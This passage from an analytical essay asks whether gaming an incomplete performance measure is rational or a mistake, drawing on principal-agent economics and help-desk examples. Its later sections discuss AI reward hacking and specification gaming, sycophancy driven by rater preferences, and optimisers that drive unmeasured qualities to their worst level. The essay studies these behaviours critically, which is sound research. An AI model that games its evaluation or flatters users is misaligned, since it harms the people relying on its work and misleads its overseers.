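# Gaming an incomplete performance measure: rational behaviour or agent error?

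## What does it mean to game an incomplete measure, and what would count as an error?

Organisations often cannot measure what they want, so they measure something related and reward people for that. Schools use test scores, universities use citations, and software firms use lines of code. Gaming means raising such a number in ways that do not serve the purpose behind the measure, or that harm that purpose. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied gaming, and they disagree about whether the people or machines that do it are behaving sensibly or making a mistake. Much of the disagreement arises because they do not say what the behaviour is supposed to achieve.

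The accounting magazine Strategic Finance gives the example of a company that wants better service for people with computer problems, so it judges each IT help desk technician by the number of tickets (requests for help) closed per shift. Some technicians pick the easy tickets and leave the hard ones in the queue, sometimes for weeks.

The manager is the *principal*, who sets the reward and wants some outcome from it. The technician is the *agent*, whose behaviour earns the reward; an AI system can be an agent too. The *true objective* is fast, reliable help with every kind of problem. The *proxy measure*, which the manager counts and rewards instead, is the number of tickets closed. The scheme is an *incomplete specification* of what the manager wants because the count leaves out things he cares about or weighs them wrongly.

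In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes proxies that leave out some features, proxies that include the right features but weight them wrongly, and proxies that merely correlate with what matters. The ticket count leaves out whether the technician was patient with the caller, and it gives a forgotten password the same weight as a failed server.

A technician could also log tickets as closed that he never closed, or that never existed. Strategic Finance calls this reporting distortion, and calls picking easy work operational distortion. Inventing tickets is lying, and we can see what is wrong with it without a theory of rationality. Picking easy tickets is more puzzling, because every entry in the log is true.

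Writers differ over whether gaming has to be deliberate. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, define it as "reactive subversion", such as "hitting the target and missing the point". They expect none of it from "honest triers", who share the aims of the people above them and do not manipulate their figures. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that a measure can diverge from its goal without anyone intending it or being aware of it. The wider sense of gaming is more useful. It covers raising the proxy measure in ways that do not serve the true objective, knowingly or not, and so includes interesting cases that the narrower sense rules out, such as a technician who sincerely thought he was helping.

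The wider sense also fits machines. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the system flipped the block over instead of stacking it. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking, a name they also use for cheating on a task stated in a prompt.

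Two well-known laws describe the general pattern. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something. In the account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line. Most people now know it in Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Both laws describe what happens to the measure, and neither settles whether the person responding to it reasons well.

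A gap between measure and goal does not prove that anyone gamed the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, list several ways such a gap can arise, and the most basic one doesn't require anyone to intend it. If a score equals true quality plus random noise, selecting the top scorers means selecting for good luck as well as quality. The technician with this month's highest count is probably good at the job, but he probably also had an easy month.

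### Rational for what?

Economists mostly use "rational" in the sense that Herbert Simon calls substantive in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the achievement of given goals under given constraints. On this definition, the actor's goals are the only thing about him that matters, and we can't judge whether he behaved rationally without specifying them.

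Suppose an easy ticket takes ten minutes and is worth one unit of value to the company, while a hard one takes two hours and is worth twenty. In an eight-hour shift, a technician could close 48 easy tickets and produce 48 units of value, or close four hard ones and produce 80. The easy tickets are the better choice if he wants a per-ticket bonus, which would be twelve times as large, but the worse choice if he wants to do the company the most good, because they produce 40 per cent less value.

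Simon adds that psychologists usually call behaviour rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which he calls procedural rationality. Behaviour can be rational in one of these two senses but not the other. A technician who takes whatever is at the top of the screen, where the software happens to put the short jobs, earns the best bonus available without deliberating. Another might reason carefully from the false belief that callers only want speed.

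Simon also describes an unmistakable failure. An experimenter shows people a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are of one kind and 30 per cent of another, and rewards them for each correct prediction. Always predicting the more common symbol gets 70 per cent right, but almost nobody does that. People look for a pattern and end up predicting each symbol about as often as it occurs, which gets 58 per cent right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This is easy to call an error because the experimenter fixed the objective in advance. At the help desk, though, the manager has one objective, the bonus rewards another, and the technician may have a third.

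### Four explanations of the same technician

He may know that hard tickets matter to users and pick easy ones because he also knows that they pay. Picking easy tickets is then his *best response*, the behaviour that best serves his own objective under the rules, and he has made no error. John and colleagues put "gamed" in scare quotes for this reason. Bevan and Hood also describe "reactive gamers", who broadly share the goals of the people in charge but game the system when they have reason and opportunity. In their example, a voter complained to Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign that because family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, local health trusts in many cases would not book appointments further ahead.

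Or he may want to help users and believe that closing tickets is the same as helping them. Accounting researchers call this *surrogation*, coming to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. He shares the manager's aim but his behaviour fails to serve it, so he is mistaken by his own standards. If his belief is the problem, he should want to change once he hears about the user who has waited three weeks.

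The technician may also have stopped thinking much about users and just like to see the count climb. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) uses the title phrase for adopting a value from outside, typically a simplified measure, without adapting it to one's own circumstances. In this case the technician's aim has changed, though his beliefs may all be true. Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools. Administrators had to chase the rankings even where their own values hadn't changed, because a fall reduced donations and applications. Most prospective students, by contrast, seem to have come to care about the rankings directly and to want the "best" school, meaning the highest ranked. A value-captured technician can be perfectly rational by Simon's substantive standard, since he pursues the goal he has. Nguyen thinks he has still lost something, because institutions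 shape their metrics to suit themselves and not any particular person's life. That is a criticism of the goal, and it would apply even if the technician's reasoning were faultless.

Finally, he may want the money but have misread the rules. In the invented example, the small print might deduct twelve tickets' worth of bonus for each hard ticket still open at the end of the shift. If he games the count by closing 48 easy tickets and leaving the four hard ones open, he then earns nothing, whereas closing the four hard ones would have earned him the bonus for four. This mistake is *shrouding*, a failure to take account of some feature of an incentive scheme because it is hard to see or reason about. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2025) reports field and laboratory experiments showing that workers overlook parts of complicated pay schemes, and that a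 fairly small amount of this can shift behaviour a lot. In that setting the confusion benefited the employer, as workers put in more effort than fully rational ones would have, and efficiency improved. So an agent may also behave well because he has misunderstood the contract.

The manager may have made a mistake too. Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets assumes that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming will stay small. A manager who never considered either assumption has a false belief of his own. Manheim's later *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) traces bad measures to several causes, including confusion about the goal and convenience. The h-index, a score for a scientist's output, for example, owes much to the easy availability of citation data. According to the programmers' magazine ACM Queue, many companies reward a programmer who writes 1,000 lines of unreadable,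 buggy code in a day over a colleague who writes 100 good ones, because the first looks more productive.

A crude measure can still be a sensible choice. Neth points out that people can base decisions on proxies when the true values are too complicated to measure. If checking every ticket for quality would cost the company more than the cherry-picking does, counting tickets may be the manager's own best response. The manager may also have a less innocent reason to keep the measure. Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target often want to show success, and may hold back when they notice people manipulating the outcome. A manager whose own boss reads the ticket count might be content with easy tickets.

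### Telling the explanations apart

The manager can't tell from the count alone which kind of technician they have. Bevan and Hood make the same point about health targets. A good figure could mean that all is well, that people are neglecting whatever isn't measured, that their actions are defeating the target's purpose, or that someone has doctored the data. To learn more, somebody has to change the scheme, compare different agents, or ask them.

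| Why he picks easy tickets | If the bonus ends | If the bonus moves to another number | If he reasons better | If someone asks whether this is what the manager wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pays | He stops | He follows the money | He does it more | "No", if he is candid |
| He believes the count is service | He carries on | He carries on, unless he takes the new number as news about service | He does it less | "Yes", and he means it |
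| He values the count itself | He carries on while he can see the count | He carries on | He does it more | "No", or he recites his old values |
| He misreads what pays | He stops | He follows the changes he notices | It depends on what he had overlooked | "No", but he is wrong about what it earns him |

Ending the bonus shows which people were acting for the money. Hanoi's rat bounty of 1902 is a clear example. French officials paid for rats' tails, and some residents began breeding rats. When the programme ended, as John and colleagues recount, people released the now worthless animals. The breeders very likely knew all along that supplying tails was not the same as improving public health.

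A help desk case would be harder to judge. After two years of picking easy tickets, a technician may keep doing it from habit, without holding a false belief or valuing the count for its own sake. Strategic Finance reports a chess-betting experiment by Jeremiah Bentley in which a bias towards the measured quantity persisted after the supervision that had produced it ended. It interprets this as a sign of changed belief, but habit could produce much the same behaviour. Stopping a bonus also leaves an incentive in place if the technician expects the count to be considered when he asks for promotion. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Governments became intensely interested in their position although no concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen counts this as value capture, and he may be right,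 but governments also want good publicity.

Changing what the manager pays for can reveal more than paying nothing. Officials in Hanoi first bought whole rat corpses, and soon after they switched to buying tails, people saw tailless rats running about the city. Behaviour that tracks the payment so closely is strong evidence that the payment drives it. But people may also take a new measure as information about what counts as good work. If the bonus now depends on satisfaction ratings, a technician who wants to serve users may conclude that good service means high ratings. His behaviour will then follow the bonus even though he does not care about the money. A better test makes one obvious change to the pay rule and hides another in the small print. Someone who understands the scheme and wants the pay will respond to both.

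Reasoning ability is the hardest of these to interpret. Abler agents should game more if gaming is the competent pursuit of a goal, and less if it comes from confusion about the goal. Krakovna and colleagues argue along the first of these lines for machine learning. They say that when a reward is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, and they blame the specification, not the algorithm. But if an agent has misread the pay rule, greater ability could lead to more gaming or less. The technician who overlooked the penalty would game less if he understood it, while the workers that Abeler and colleagues studied would have put in less effort if they had fully understood their contracts. Ability also changes how much an agent gains by gaming. A technician who can clear a hard ticket in half an hour lowers his count by two tickets by taking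 it, while a slower colleague lowers his by eleven.

The remaining option is to ask the technician. If he admits that the manager would not want this and carries on, he cannot claim to have misunderstood the goal. If he insists that it is good service, he may believe it, or he may be protecting his bonus. His answer could also mislead in a subtler way, which Nguyen calls application capture. A person sincerely describes his values in the old terms while using a metric to decide what to do from day to day. An academic might say that she cares about truth and understanding, then judge each of her papers by its citations. Similarly, the technician would tell the manager that users come first. How he acts when somebody shows him the three-week-old ticket is better evidence than what he says, provided he does not suspect that the manager is measuring that too.

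## Why does a rational agent neglect what is not measured?

Economists have a standard model of the technician who picks easy tickets because they pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built it to explain why employers often pay a flat wage, even when they can measure some of the work well and their staff would respond to a bonus. The explanation depends on how a worker with several tasks behaves when only some of them earn money.

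Their first example is the American argument over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the money to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and more on the basic skills the tests measure. If teaching were a single task, the supporters would have a strong case, since a bonus could only change how hard teachers work at it. When there are two tasks, a bonus for one also changes how people divide their time between them.

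### The multitask model

The agent decides how much effort to put into each task, and finds effort burdensome. The principal benefits from all of his effort but may be unable to observe the benefit, so she bases his pay on one or more signals, each of which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. His pay is a fixed sum plus a set rate per unit of each signal. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the agent dislikes risk, that luck follows a normal distribution, and that effort becomes steadily more burdensome as the agent supplies more of it.

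Given the pay rates, the agent chooses the efforts that make this quantity as large as possible:

(pay rate × expected signal, summed over the signals) − private cost of effort

The fixed sum does not affect the agent's choice because he receives it whatever he does. Luck does not affect it either, because it makes his income riskier by the same amount however he divides his effort. The principal's benefit is not part of his payoff. A teacher may know exactly what curiosity is worth to the school and still divide his effort the same way, unless knowing it changes how he feels about the work.

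Whether a bonus for one task harms another depends on how effort on the first changes the cost of effort on the second. The agent works at each task until the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost of a little more, equals what that effort earns. If a bonus makes a teacher put more effort into tested skills, and this leaves him more tired or shorter of time for untested skills, he will cut back on those. Economists call such tasks substitutes. For each extra unit of effort on tested skills, he cuts effort on untested skills by a ratio usually written C12/C22. C12 is the rate at which effort on tested skills raises the marginal cost of effort on untested skills, and C22 is the rate at which effort on untested skills raises that same marginal cost. If the ratio is one half, each extra unit of effort on tested skills takes half a unit from untested skills.

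C12 can also be negative. A teacher who has drilled a class in arithmetic may find it easier to interest them in harder problems, and a bonus for arithmetic then produces more of both. So the model implies that people neglect unmeasured tasks only when those tasks compete with measured ones for the same time or energy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom spend most of the paper on the case where tasks compete fully for the agent's attention. He minds only how much he works in total, not which tasks he works on. They add that people like working up to a point and will work that much without extra pay, which most earlier models had left out. In their example of a contractor remodelling a house, the owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. On a flat fee, he works the hours he doesn't mind working and, because he has no preference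 among the tasks, divides his time as the owner prefers.

Now the owner offers a bonus for finishing on time. An hour spent on punctuality earns the contractor something, an hour spent on advice earns him nothing, and both cost him the same. He therefore spends no time on advice. The size of the bonus doesn't matter, and a dollar would do it as surely as a thousand. (An owner for whom the job is worthless without the unmeasured part should stick to the flat fee, which is where the designer's side of the problem begins.)

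This result is extreme because the contractor had no preference between the tasks, so even the smallest reward for one makes him choose it. Somebody who cared a little about giving good advice would need a larger bonus to stop, and would probably do so gradually.

The model describes neglect more naturally than fraud. To illustrate how tests distort teaching, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed answers to a statewide test to her geography students to improve her own rating. She was cheating, not moving effort from one kind of teaching to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a modeller can treat manipulating the measure as one more activity, which the agent will do when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That is easy to write down, but the interesting question is probably why so many of her colleagues with the same incentive didn't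 cheat.

### A worked example

Suppose that the help desk technician has one unit of effort to spend in a shift and two tasks to spend it on. Task 1 is clearing tickets. Task 2 is showing callers how to avoid the same trouble next time. The quality of each task equals the square root of the effort he puts into it, so quadrupling the effort only doubles the quality. The manager values both tasks equally, and the true objective is the sum of the two qualities:

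value = √(effort on task 1) + √(effort on task 2)

The best split is 0.5 and 0.5, which gives each task a quality of 0.71 and a value of 1.41. With any other split, moving a little effort to the task that has less would raise its quality by more than it lowered the other's.

The manager scores only task 1. A share L of the technician's motivation comes from the score, and the remaining 1 − L comes from wanting what the manager wants. Task 1 gets a weight of L from the score and 1 − L from the shared aim, which add up to 1. Task 2 gets only the 1 − L. The technician therefore maximises

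√(effort on task 1) + (1 − L) × √(effort on task 2)

At the agent's best split, moving a little effort from one task to the other gains him nothing. Each unit of added effort gains him 1 ÷ (2√effort) on task 1 and (1 − L) ÷ (2√effort) on task 2, where "effort" is the amount he already puts into that task. The two gains are equal when the effort on task 2 is (1 − L)² times the effort on task 1. At L = 0.5 that is a quarter, so he puts 0.8 into task 1 and 0.2 into task 2, and the value to the manager is 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

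| Share of motivation from the score (L) | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Score | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

From the top row to the bottom, the score rises by 41 per cent while the value falls by 29 per cent. A manager who looked only at the score would think the scheme was working better and better. If the technician's motives are as described, he makes no mistake in any row.

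At L = 0.25 the technician has cut his effort on task 2 by more than a quarter, but the manager has lost only about 1 per cent of the value, because near the best split a little effort does almost as much good on one task as on the other. The manager loses more value in the final step, from L = 0.75 to 1, than in the three earlier steps combined. So it matters a lot whether an agent cares slightly about the unmeasured task or not at all.

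An agent who cares more about the unmeasured task than the principal does can undo the distortion. If the technician at L = 0.5 thought task 2 twice as important as the manager does, his weights would be 1 and 1, and he would choose the ideal split. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) develops this idea for company boards, which can measure profit better than environmental and social effects. A board can tie a chief executive's pay strongly to profit if it has hired one who cares more about those effects than the board does.

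AI researchers have studied the case in the bottom row of the table. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose only link to its owner's wishes is the objective the owner gives it. The owner cares about several attributes of the world but names only some of them in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the robot could improve its objective by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a named one, so the optimisation would not have converged.

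Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that wants its recommendation system to produce advertising revenue, good-quality engagement, varied content and a healthy community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. This is the square-root example in another form, since reaching any level uses up resources equal to its square. The total is highest, at 20, when each level is 5. A system that optimises only the first two raises each to 7.1, and if the other two can fall no lower than zero, the total is 14.1. The company has lost 29 per cent, as in the table. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under fairly general conditions, the loss has no limit if an attribute left out of the measure can fall far enough. A recommendation system could make a community actively unhealthy, whereas the technician can do no worse than ignore his callers' education.

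### Does incomplete evaluation make gaming inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to current AI systems. The AI system is the agent and its designer is the principal. The pay scheme is whatever evaluates the system's output, such as human ratings, automatic tests, or a reward model (a second system trained to predict which outputs people prefer). They argue that reward hacking is structural in such arrangements and that developers cannot remove it by fixing one fault after another.

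Their main result rests on four axioms, which they hope nobody working on AI alignment could deny:

- Output has more than one dimension of quality.
- The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
- The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The system's resources are finite.

They also assume that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. The weight on each measured quality is L times its weight in the evaluation plus (1 − L) times the principal's own weight. The weight on each unmeasured quality is only (1 − L) times the principal's weight. They call L the "alignment gap" and require it to lie strictly between 0 and 1. In their model, more effort always improves a quality, but at a diminishing rate.

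Proposition 1 has three parts. First, the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the principal would want, and puts in strictly less whenever the ideal and actual allocations both give every quality some effort. Second, the actual allocation differs from the ideal one. Third, the principal gets less value than the same effort could have produced.

The proof compares the agent's weight on each quality with the principal's. The ratio is 1 − L for an unmeasured quality and higher for a measured one, because the evaluation adds to the agent's weight. Suppose the agent gave an unmeasured quality more than the ideal effort. Because returns diminish, he would be accepting a smaller marginal return than at the ideal. But he accepts the same marginal return on every quality, and every other quality has at least as high a ratio, so he would also give more than the ideal effort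 to all the others. That would take more effort than he has, which is a contradiction.

This argument is sound, and it proves slightly more than Wang and Huang use it for. Their lemma establishes a strict shortfall only when effort turns into quality in the same way on every dimension, but the argument does not need that condition. The second and third parts, however, need an exception. Suppose the principal values task 1 ten times as much as task 2, quality on each task is the logarithm of one plus effort, and the agent has one unit of effort. If all of it goes to task 1, the last small amount is still worth five times as much as the first small amount on task 2 would be. The principal therefore wants all the effort on task 1, and an agent scored only on task 1 supplies it, so neither of them loses anything.

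The second axiom raises a more serious difficulty. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score does not solve the problem, because compressing every quality into one number loses the most information. But a single number does no harm if it rises and falls with everything that matters in the right proportions. If the manager could pay the technician on the sum of the two qualities, the technician would choose 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the value of L, even though one number covers two dimensions. The distortion comes from giving some qualities no weight in the evaluation. In practice evaluators do leave out qualities they can't see or don't check, so the conclusion will usually hold, but the fact that a score has fewer dimensions than the work is not enough to establish it.

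A second proposition concerns AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, such as whether the system used it properly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. Ten tools can have 45 pairs and so 55 qualities, and twenty can have 210. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the fraction of qualities they cover shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without bound.

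The counting is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because some qualities matter more than others. If we add a hundred unmeasured qualities to the help desk example, each worth a thousandth as much as clearing tickets, coverage drops from a half to under 1 per cent. Yet the hundred together deserve only about 0.005 per cent of the technician's effort, and the manager would hardly notice if the technician ignored them. Tools may well make gaming worse, but that depends on whether the unchecked interactions are important.

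### Can the theory predict which qualities will suffer?

Wang and Huang acknowledge that Proposition 1 is a special case of the 1991 result. The contribution they claim is a *distortion index* that a developer could compute before releasing a system. The index for a quality is the agent's weight on it divided by the principal's weight. For an unmeasured quality, the index is 1 − L. For a measured one, the developer can often work out the evaluation's weight from the reward model, and can ask experts or users what the true weight should be. Employers cannot inspect most human pay schemes in a comparable way.

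Two of their claims fail in simple cases. The first is that, when effort turns into quality in the same way on every dimension, a quality with a higher index gets more effort. The second is that a measured quality gets more effort than it should if its index is above 1, and less if its index is below 1.

The ranking of effort by index can fail when the manager values the tasks unequally. Suppose she values task 2 three times as much as task 1 but scores only task 1, and L is 0.5. The indices are 1 for task 1 and 0.5 for task 2, so the technician's weights are 1 and 1.5. With square roots, he divides his effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, giving 0.31 to task 1 and 0.69 to task 2. Task 2 gets more than twice the effort with half the index. Proposition 1 still holds, because task 2 should have had 0.9. The published proof of the ranking treats the principal's weights as equal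 across qualities, although the model does not require this.

The threshold of 1 fails even when the true weights are equal. In an example with three equally valuable tasks and L at 0.5, the evaluation gives task 1 a weight of 1.2, task 2 a weight of 5 and task 3 none, while the principal would give each a weight of 1. The indices are then 1.1, 3 and 0.5. Their squares are 1.21, 9 and 0.25, so task 1 gets 0.12 of the effort, task 2 gets 0.86 and task 3 gets 0.02, when the ideal is 0.33 each. Task 1 has an index above 1, and the evaluation rewards it more than the principal would, but it receives about a third of the effort it should because the evaluation weights task 2 much more heavily. In the two-task example, the threshold fails in the opposite direction. At L = 0.5 the index for task 1 is exactly 1, which seems harmless, but the technician gives it 0.8 of the effort when the ideal is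 0.5.

An agent with a fixed amount of effort responds only to relative weights. If all his weights doubled, every index would double and he would behave as before, so no fixed number can separate too much effort from too little. The dividing point lies between the lowest index and the highest. In the three-task case it is about 1.87, the square root of the average of the squared indices.

This suggests how to repair the claim. As long as every quality gets some effort and the indices are not all the same, the quality with the highest index always gets more effort than it should, and the one with the lowest always gets less. For qualities in between, we need the full calculation to tell whether they get too much or too little. The repaired claim still supports one of Wang and Huang's applications, which is to sycophancy (the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear). If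 human raters can't easily tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, their ratings will overweight satisfaction relative to accuracy. If those are the only two qualities, satisfaction has the higher index, so the system will put too much effort into pleasing people.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, has since used the same name for a different index. It measures how few test questions target each quality compared with the best-covered one. High values indicate danger, whereas low values of the original index indicate neglect, and the formula uses neither the principal's weights nor L. If a set of tests has no questions about honesty, honesty gets the maximum value of 1, which is a useful warning. But the best-covered quality always gets a zero, even if the system is putting effort into it at the expense of everything else.

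Neither index deserves much weight until someone has checked it against the behaviour of real systems. Wang and Huang propose suitable experiments, such as giving the same model more tools and seeing whether it does worse on qualities that are not evaluated, but they report none.

### Behaving as if

The models in this section all assume that the agent makes some quantity as large as possible. Wang and Huang's third axiom is much weaker. It requires only that the system respond to its evaluation, which an agent could do by habit, imitation or a crude rule of thumb. They therefore also assume that the system maximises, and defend this by saying that it only has to behave as such a maximiser would, without literally maximising anything. This is the usual "as if" position in economics, that a model should be judged by its predictions and need not describe the process behind the behaviour.

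That position is reasonable for predicting what a system will neglect. It is much less useful for deciding whether the neglect involves a mistake, because that depends on the process behind it. For example, three technicians might all put 0.8 of their effort into clearing tickets and 0.2 into helping callers avoid trouble.

The first agent cares equally about the bonus and the company's aims. He knows that callers lose out, but given his weights of 1 and 0.5, this is the outcome he wants.

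The second does not care about the bonus and wants only to serve the company. But because the manager never scores task 2, he has concluded that it must matter half as much as task 1, so his weights are also 1 and 0.5. He is wrong, and he does worse by his own standard, producing a value of 1.34 when he could have produced 1.41. This is a mild form of surrogation. In the extreme form, he would give all his effort to clearing tickets, like the technician at L = 1.

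The third does four parts tickets to one part advice because the man who trained him did.

The same equation, with L at 0.5, describes all three. The theory therefore establishes that gaming needs no error, since the first technician games the count without making one, but not that any particular case is free of error, because the second technician would look the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, makes the modest claim that such accounts explain neglect "without assuming a malicious agent". These accounts don't need to assume a confused agent either, but they can't rule one out.

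With two tasks, the equation fits any technician who favours the measured one, because setting L to 1 minus the square root of the ratio of task 2's effort to task 1's reproduces the split. Even a technician who chose 0.74 and 0.26 at random would have an L of 0.41. A single observed split therefore can't be evidence against the equation or for the agent's rationality.

Wang and Huang would instead estimate L by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. For the first technician, who returns to an even split without the score, this correctly gives 0.5. The second keeps the same split, so the comparison gives an L of zero, which in their model means perfect alignment with the principal. But a perfectly aligned technician would divide his effort equally, and the second doesn't. Anyone who knows the ideal split can therefore tell that something other than the score is affecting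 his choice, whether a false belief or, as with the third technician, a habit.

They also propose a consistency test from consumer theory, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Roughly, an agent who chooses one option when he could have afforded another should not choose the other when the first was cheaper. If his choices never conflict, directly or through a chain of comparisons, some objective would explain them all. The second technician passes even though he is mistaken about the company's interests, because he pursues his idea of them consistently. Passing also does not show that the objective is a weighted sum of the kind the model needs.

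Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat any agent as a combination of a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is how it turns wants into actions, including all its biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the agent wanted. They argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Among the simplest explanations of any behaviour are that the agent is perfectly rational and wants exactly what it does at each moment, and that it wants the reverse and always picks the option it wants least. To infer what the agent wants, an observer has to make assumptions about it that its behaviour can't supply.

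Models in which the agent's competence causes the harm also assume that competence. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed proxy produces a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. They attribute the catastrophe to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". But their agent is competent by definition, because it chooses whichever policy earns the most expected proxy reward in an environment it knows. They prove that competence can be enough to cause the damage. If a real system did similar damage, an investigator would still have to find out how well it had understood its situation.

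The tests in the previous section's table depend on assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, for example that ending a bonus removes a technician's reason to chase the count but doesn't change his beliefs about good service. We usually have some basis for such assumptions about people, and most managers would accept this one about most technicians. It's less obvious what to assume about an AI system, whose training may have shaped its aims and its understanding of the task at the same time.

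## If the agent responds rationally, has the designer made a mistake?

Managers often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Kerr collected examples from armies, universities and companies in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995, first published in 1975). He argued that most of the people in them were responding sensibly to badly designed rewards.

Kerr compares American soldiers in two wars, assuming that most men on the front line mainly want to get home alive. In the Second World War they went home when their side had won, so they had a reason to obey orders that helped win the war. In Vietnam a soldier went home when his tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war, and a mutineer was more likely to be given a period of rest than to be punished. Kerr suggests that obeying some orders there would have been "personally irrational".

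The argument works better for an army than for a single soldier. One man who hung back in 1944 would hardly have delayed the victory, so the promise of going home afterwards gave him little personal reason to take a hill. Punishment, loyalty or pressure from comrades must have provided much of the motivation.

Kerr's other cases don't have this weakness. Universities hope for good teaching but promote professors almost entirely for research, so he calls it rational for professors to concentrate on research at their students' expense. The claims division of a large insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but usually kept quiet about overpayments. Writing to the surgeon about a doubtful claim would also have made it harder to meet a separate two-day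 standard for paying claims. New staff soon learned the unofficial rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

The company's pay rises did little to correct this. An outstanding worker got a 5 per cent rise, an ordinary one 4 and a grossly negligent one 3, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. Kerr remarks that the company hoped for performance but rewarded attendance, and attendance is what it got. It didn't always get even attendance, because a long absence counted the same as a short one, so a worker with two absences on his record could stay off sick until the first had expired.

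Kerr gives four general causes of such schemes:

- *Fascination with an "objective" criterion.* Managers look for simple numbers, even for work too unpredictable to suit them.
- *Overemphasis on highly visible behaviours.* A professor can show people a publication more easily than a good lesson.
- *Hypocrisy.* The rewarder may be getting what he wants while claiming to want something else.
- *Emphasis on morality or equity rather than efficiency.* A concern for fairness may rule out the most effective scheme.

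A designer who claims to want one thing but deliberately rewards another has made no mistake about incentives. In Kerr's example, defence lawyers pay for much of judges' election campaigns in many American jurisdictions, where the law bars prosecutors from contributing. The judges promise voters that they will be tough on crime. If they are then lenient, the voters may feel cheated, but the lawyers have got the leniency they paid for. Similarly, a famous university that praises teaching but promotes staff for their research may simply prefer research.

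Fairness can also be a good reason for a scheme that motivates people badly. Fixed tours in Vietnam gave soldiers less reason to win than keeping them in combat until victory would have, but they spread the danger among more men. Kerr nevertheless thinks that managers often don't know what they are rewarding. He advises them to find out, and expects most of them to be surprised.

### Gaming that a well-informed designer would accept

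Economists usually start from the opposite assumption, that the designer knows how the agent will respond and chooses the best scheme available to her. For years their standard model couldn't describe Kerr's cases, because it assumed the designer could pay directly for whatever she cared about. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, calls this a "continuing embarrassment" and sets out the models that overcame it. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie developed one of them, a simple version of the multitask model, in 1994. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses such a model to describe every performance measure by how much it distorts behaviour and how much risk it brings. Distortion is easiest to understand with risk left out.

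Suppose the help desk technician can put effort into solving callers' problems (a1) or into splitting one problem into several tickets (a2). Each unit of effort on solving problems is worth 1 to the company and adds 1 to the ticket count, while each unit on splitting tickets is worth nothing to the company and adds 2 to the count.

value = a1

measure = a1 + 2a2

cost to the technician = ½a1² + ½a2²

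In this example, splitting tickets is wasted effort that the manager ends up paying for. It doesn't make problems harder to solve, so it doesn't crowd out real work.

If she pays him b per ticket, he increases each activity until a little more of it would cost him as much as it earns. With this cost formula, the marginal cost of an activity equals the amount of it he does, so he chooses a1 = b and a2 = 2b. He puts twice as much effort into gaming as into real work, whatever the rate.

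The surplus, meaning the value of his work minus the cost of his effort, is b − ½b² − ½(2b)², or b − 2.5b². His pay doesn't appear because it only moves money from her to him. She can adjust his fixed salary to divide the surplus between them.

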